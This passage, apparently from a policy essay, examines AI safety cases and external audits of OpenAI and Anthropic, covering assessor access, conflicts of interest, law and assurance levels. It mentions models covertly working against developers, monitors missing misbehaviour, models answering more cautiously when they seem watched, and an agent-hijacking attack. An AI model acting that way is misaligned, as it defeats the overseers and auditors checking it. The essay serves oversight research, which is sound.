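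These are one person's judgements, and the 3% matters most. If the true figure were 1%, a fourfold cut would be enough to reach 0.25%, at least for scheming. But a developer relying on a lower figure would have to justify it, and nobody yet has a test that can do so.

Joshua Clymer, who co-wrote one of the first papers on AI safety cases, is more optimistic. He thinks that with a couple of years for careful research, developers could become more than 90% confident, and perhaps more than 95%, that a superintelligent system was safe. Even 95% confidence leaves a 5% doubt, twenty times Greenblatt's limit. The two therefore seem to disagree more about how much confidence is enough, and whether companies will have the time, than about what developers can show.

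Greenblatt would prefer risk reports, in which a company sets out the evidence about how dangerous its systems are, including unfavourable evidence. He expects companies to go ahead whether or not they can make a convincing safety case, and worries that asking researchers to argue for safety will distort their judgement. Clymer values safety cases mainly because writing them clarifies researchers' thinking, for example about dangerous behaviour that is too rare for tests to catch.

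Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's complaint is an old one in their field, where engineers call a case written only to confirm a decision "paper safety". They want safety cases begun at the design stage, which would gather much of the evidence about risk that he asks for. They also warn that the success of safety cases in other industries doesn't justify using them for AI if developers leave out the methods that made them work there. But the Nimrod's safety case was written in an industry with decades of experience and still set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, so good methods evidently don't remove the temptation that worries Greenblatt.

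One remedy is to have someone else argue against the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are doubtful about formal "risk cases", which their inventors meant to replace safety cases and which the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected. The counter-cases in the DeepMind review served a similar purpose but accompanied the original safety case. They helped the reviewers explain, without using probabilities, why results from a narrow set of tests couldn't support a broad claim about safety. A case without probabilities can be useful for finding mistakes, but it is much less useful for deciding whether they matter.

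### Checks missing from the public record

The table compares the published reviews with the checks that a reviewer would apply to the owner of the emergency pump.

| Check | Review of DeepMind's case | Reviews of Anthropic's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each claim to its source | Partly, through published citations | Partly, with some internal evidence |
| Recalculate the result | No figure to recalculate | No overall figure to recalculate |
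| Change several assumptions at once | None published | None published |
| Put a range around the estimate | No, graded the evidence in words | No, graded the issues by severity |
| Look for missing routes to harm | Yes, with the reviewers' own list | Partly, by examining Anthropic's list |
| Compare with experience elsewhere | Yes, CrowdStrike and Knight Capital | Partly, with other tests and weeks of public use |
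| Test a safeguard in action | No | Yes, in the separate three-week exercise |
| Ask when the case expires | Yes, and found no measurable limit | Yes, by asking which later models it covered |

No published review appears to include an independent estimate of the probability that an AI developer's safeguards will fail, an uncertainty range for that probability, or a test of what happens when several assumptions are wrong at once. This isn't the reviewers' fault, because the developers gave them no estimate to start from.

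Without a figure, a reviewer also can't calculate how large an error would change the conclusion. METR calls an issue critical if it is likely to affect the report's key conclusion, and it found none in the Opus 4.6 report, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low". Suppose "very low" means less than one chance in 1,000 a year. An issue that tripled the estimate would be critical if the estimate were one in 2,000, but would hardly matter if it were one in a million. Without knowing the developer's estimate, a reviewer has to rely on her own sense of what "very low" means.

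The reviewers could also have rerun DeepMind's published tests with better prompts and tools to see whether Gemini's low scores reflected a lack of ability. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to run a developer's tests independently, but don't report doing so themselves.

The reviews also examine the argument but contain little about the decision it was meant to support. After Davis-Besse, GAO asked the officials involved how much the risk estimate had influenced them. Nobody seems to have published a similar account for an AI model. Outsiders still don't know whether the people who approved the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the safety case at all.

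## Who can audit an AI developer, and with what powers

The people who reviewed DeepMind's and Anthropic's safety cases saw only what the companies published or agreed to share. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), can insist on seeing more, because the safety case is a condition of the operator's licence. ONR can specify steps, such as starting up a new reactor, that the operator may not take without its consent. Its inspectors can enter the site, demand documents and make people answer questions. ONR can also order a plant to shut down, and the operator then needs consent to restart it.

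The NRC has similar powers in the United States but does not always use them. It drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, then dropped it. But FirstEnergy made its offer the day after it learned of the draft, which suggests that even an unused power can change what an operator does.

AI developers need no such licence in Britain, the United States or the European Union, so no outsider has to approve a training run or a release. At OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is the company's own safety and security committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, disclosed during a trial that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The group adds that few details are public about when or why the committee made these requests.

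Government testers can find serious faults in AI models, but they depend on the developer to let them in. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary agreements with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and at first thought that attackers couldn't exploit them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time.

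### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, on agreed claims, models and periods |
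| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Only that run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that Apollo will assess: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. The claim about internal use depends on the one about detection, because finding no attempts means little if the monitors would have missed them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will receive code, training data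 and the models' written reasoning, and will be able to question intermediate versions of the models.

METR's agreement comes closest to letting an outsider check a reliability estimate. METR can sample records from the run, including those of OpenAI's monitors, and choose what to look for. Suppose the run contains ten million attempts at tasks, and METR reads 3,000 chosen at random from those the monitors passed as clean. If it finds no misbehaviour, the 3/n shortcut supports a miss rate below one in 1,000, which still allows up to 10,000 missed cases. If METR searches where it expects trouble, it will probably find more misbehaviour, but it can't use the results to estimate the rate for the whole run.

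OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and had also wanted to examine internal incidents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) emphasises the gap, though the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

Transluce will work on site and see safety case documents as well as test results, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to study, among other things, how test results affect decisions to release a model. That would start to fill a gap in the earlier reviews.

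thezvi approves of all four choices but points out that none of the assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Their reports could show that a monitor misses too much, for example, but probably not whether the managers who can veto a training run read the dissent report before approving it.

### Access to people

Much of what an auditor needs isn't in any document. Auditors primarily need access to people, according to Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none.

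Under OpenAI's terms, Apollo may suggest people to interview, but OpenAI selects them. If other employees approach Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

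Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If Apollo can't see the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also gives the company some control over the kind of evidence that the resident inspectors had at Davis-Besse.

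OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October makes it harder for staff to speak freely. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, OpenAI said it dismissed them for sharing information inappropriately while working with outsiders on safety. The researchers say that the new agreements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants, and that the company has retreated from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after the promise, and nobody had a good answer.

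An outsider who doesn't know what the three employees shared can't tell whether they broke a reasonable rule or gave auditors something the auditors should have had anyway. Either way, an employee considering telling an assessor about a faulty monitor knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after working with outsiders. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not those who report it to a private assessor.

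Auditors also have little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. If those agents miss the same things as OpenAI's automated monitors, the investigation is a weaker check than it appears.

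An assessor inside the company may also see a model behave more cautiously than it does with other users. Krywko reports a Transluce experiment in which models gave slightly more cautious answers when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but an embedded assessor who tests a model through a staff account could easily trigger them.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

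Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic promised access "comparable to an employee's", which would let evaluators watch training, follow decisions and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. On paper, this access is much broader than under OpenAI's agreements, because it covers the company's conduct as well as its models. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

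The objection to Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its in-house safety evaluator is that Accenture already sells Anthropic's products. Nine months before the appointment, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with the firm, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. On the day of the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that AI companies shouldn't own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the condition about other business.

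Accenture is large enough to survive losing an evaluation contract, while a small firm that depends on such contracts might not be. But Accenture has more at stake in the wider partnership, because a damaging report about Claude would also hurt a product that its consultants recommend. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* notes that the arrangement isn't exclusive, so Anthropic can add evaluators that don't have this conflict.

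### Who pays, and who approves the report

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. It is also discussing a pilot with METR, in which METR would use its own money. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, but David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

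A review can still be sound when the company under review pays for it. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recovers most of its costs from the operators it regulates, but they can't hire a different regulator or negotiate a narrower inspection. An AI developer can hire a different auditor or negotiate a narrower audit, so its power to choose the auditor probably matters more than the fact that it pays.

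Developers also have a say in what reviewers publish. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post on GPT-5.6 Sol that it evaluated the model under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post. For a later review of Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide).

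The newer terms are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Dario Amodei made a similar promise for Anthropic, but kept the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material. Chiodo thinks this concedes too much from the start. Some secrecy is unavoidable because a full description of a safeguard's weak points would help attackers, but readers can't check an estimate if the company has removed the evidence for it.

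Less visible pressures also affect what reviewers write. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering several companies, METR says it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though it stands by its conclusions. A commentator on the report points to a footnote in which METR acknowledges that companies could leave the process silently at any time. If two of five companies left such a pilot after reading damaging drafts, the public would see three reassuring reports and wouldn't know that anything was missing.

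Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff may also come to like them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding was a recipe for "cultural capture". The NRC has the same problem with its resident inspectors and normally limits each to seven years at one plant. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and its first pilots may be too short for evaluators to grow close to staff.

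### What the law allows

On 29 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits their companies to outside audits. OpenAI counts its new assessments towards this commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord is voluntary, so a company that gave its auditor too little access would break its commitment but not the law.

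The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can also test a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it can't tell from the documents whether the developer is complying or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can then ask the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

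The European Commission's experts can challenge an estimate as well as check the paperwork. But the Commission doesn't approve models in advance, and its powers concern models on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Developers who signed the EU's code of practice promise to bring in outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

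California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. The law requires no independent audit. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, including for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer would therefore not break that rule by publishing an honest, reasonable estimate that was ten times too low.

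New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar approach and adds an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers. That office can examine what companies file, but the law doesn't assign an independent auditor to recalculate the companies' estimates.

Illinois goes further, because SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, though how much those auditors can question depends on the standard they apply. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 also required annual audits, before legislators removed them. Those auditors would have checked whether a developer had substantially followed its own safety protocol. Under a test like that, an auditor can object if a company promised to measure how often its monitor fails and didn't, but can't object that an estimate is too optimistic unless the protocol requires a conservative one. Such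 an audit would also have found nothing wrong when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, since the company was then following a weaker policy.

Two Californian bills from 2025 concern auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. Certification would have been voluntary, and whether certifiers judged a developer's estimates would have depended on the standards they set. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and let people report their misconduct, but it did not specify how deeply auditors could examine a developer.

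In November, Ziosi and colleagues described the federal government as still grappling with these questions, and Congress had not yet passed an equivalent law. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have come closer to nuclear licensing. It would have set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and banned the release of advanced systems outside that programme, so government testers could have produced their own estimates.

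| Body | Can it demand records? | Must it approve in advance? | Can it stop an activity? | Can it question an estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONR | Yes | Yes, for steps it names | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission | Yes | No | It can seek a model's withdrawal, backed by fines | Yes |
| California, under SB 53 | Only the reports the law lists | No | No, it can only seek fines | Only if the claim is false or misleading |
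| OpenAI's assessors | Only what OpenAI agreed to share | No | No | Yes, within the agreed scope |

Lawsuits and investigations can force developers to disclose more. A court can order a company to hand over documents, and the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI developers, can demand them too. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Lawsuits and investigations usually come after something has gone wrong, as GAO's audit did at Davis-Besse.

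### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit can support. They consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for all frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the researchers' near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the whole organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

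On that description, AAL-2 is probably the lowest level at which a reviewer could recalculate a reliability estimate from its original evidence. Suppose a developer plants 1,000 harmful actions to test its monitor and reports that the monitor missed two, a miss rate of 0.2%. An auditor at AAL-1 could work out that two misses in 1,000 show only that the rate is below about 0.63%, with 95% confidence. With the raw logs at AAL-2, she might discover that staff had thrown out eight more misses as faulty tests. If those tests were valid, the rate is 10 in 1,008, or about 1%, five times the reported figure. At AAL-4 she could also rule out that anyone had deleted failed tests before she arrived.

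METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it raw records of the kind AAL-2 requires, but only for one training run and without the view of the whole company. Accenture's access to Anthropic could reach AAL-2 if it turns out as described, although Accenture would be less independent than Brundage and colleagues want. They call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Several of these researchers work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which stand to gain from more auditing, but the proposed overseer would constrain those organisations too.

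Developers accept recalculation in principle. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says outsiders may rerun a company's tests, particularly when a result is surprising or close to a danger threshold. It warns that outsiders may be unable to repeat a test exactly if the method depends on company secrets, and that models give varying answers to the same prompt. That variation is a reason to repeat a test more often and report a range. The Forum also lets developers choose when and how deeply to involve outsiders, whereas Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and widen an audit when they find a problem. Under the Forum's approach, a developer could invite an auditor to recheck the monitor's miss rate without ever showing her the tests of whether anybody responds to its alerts.
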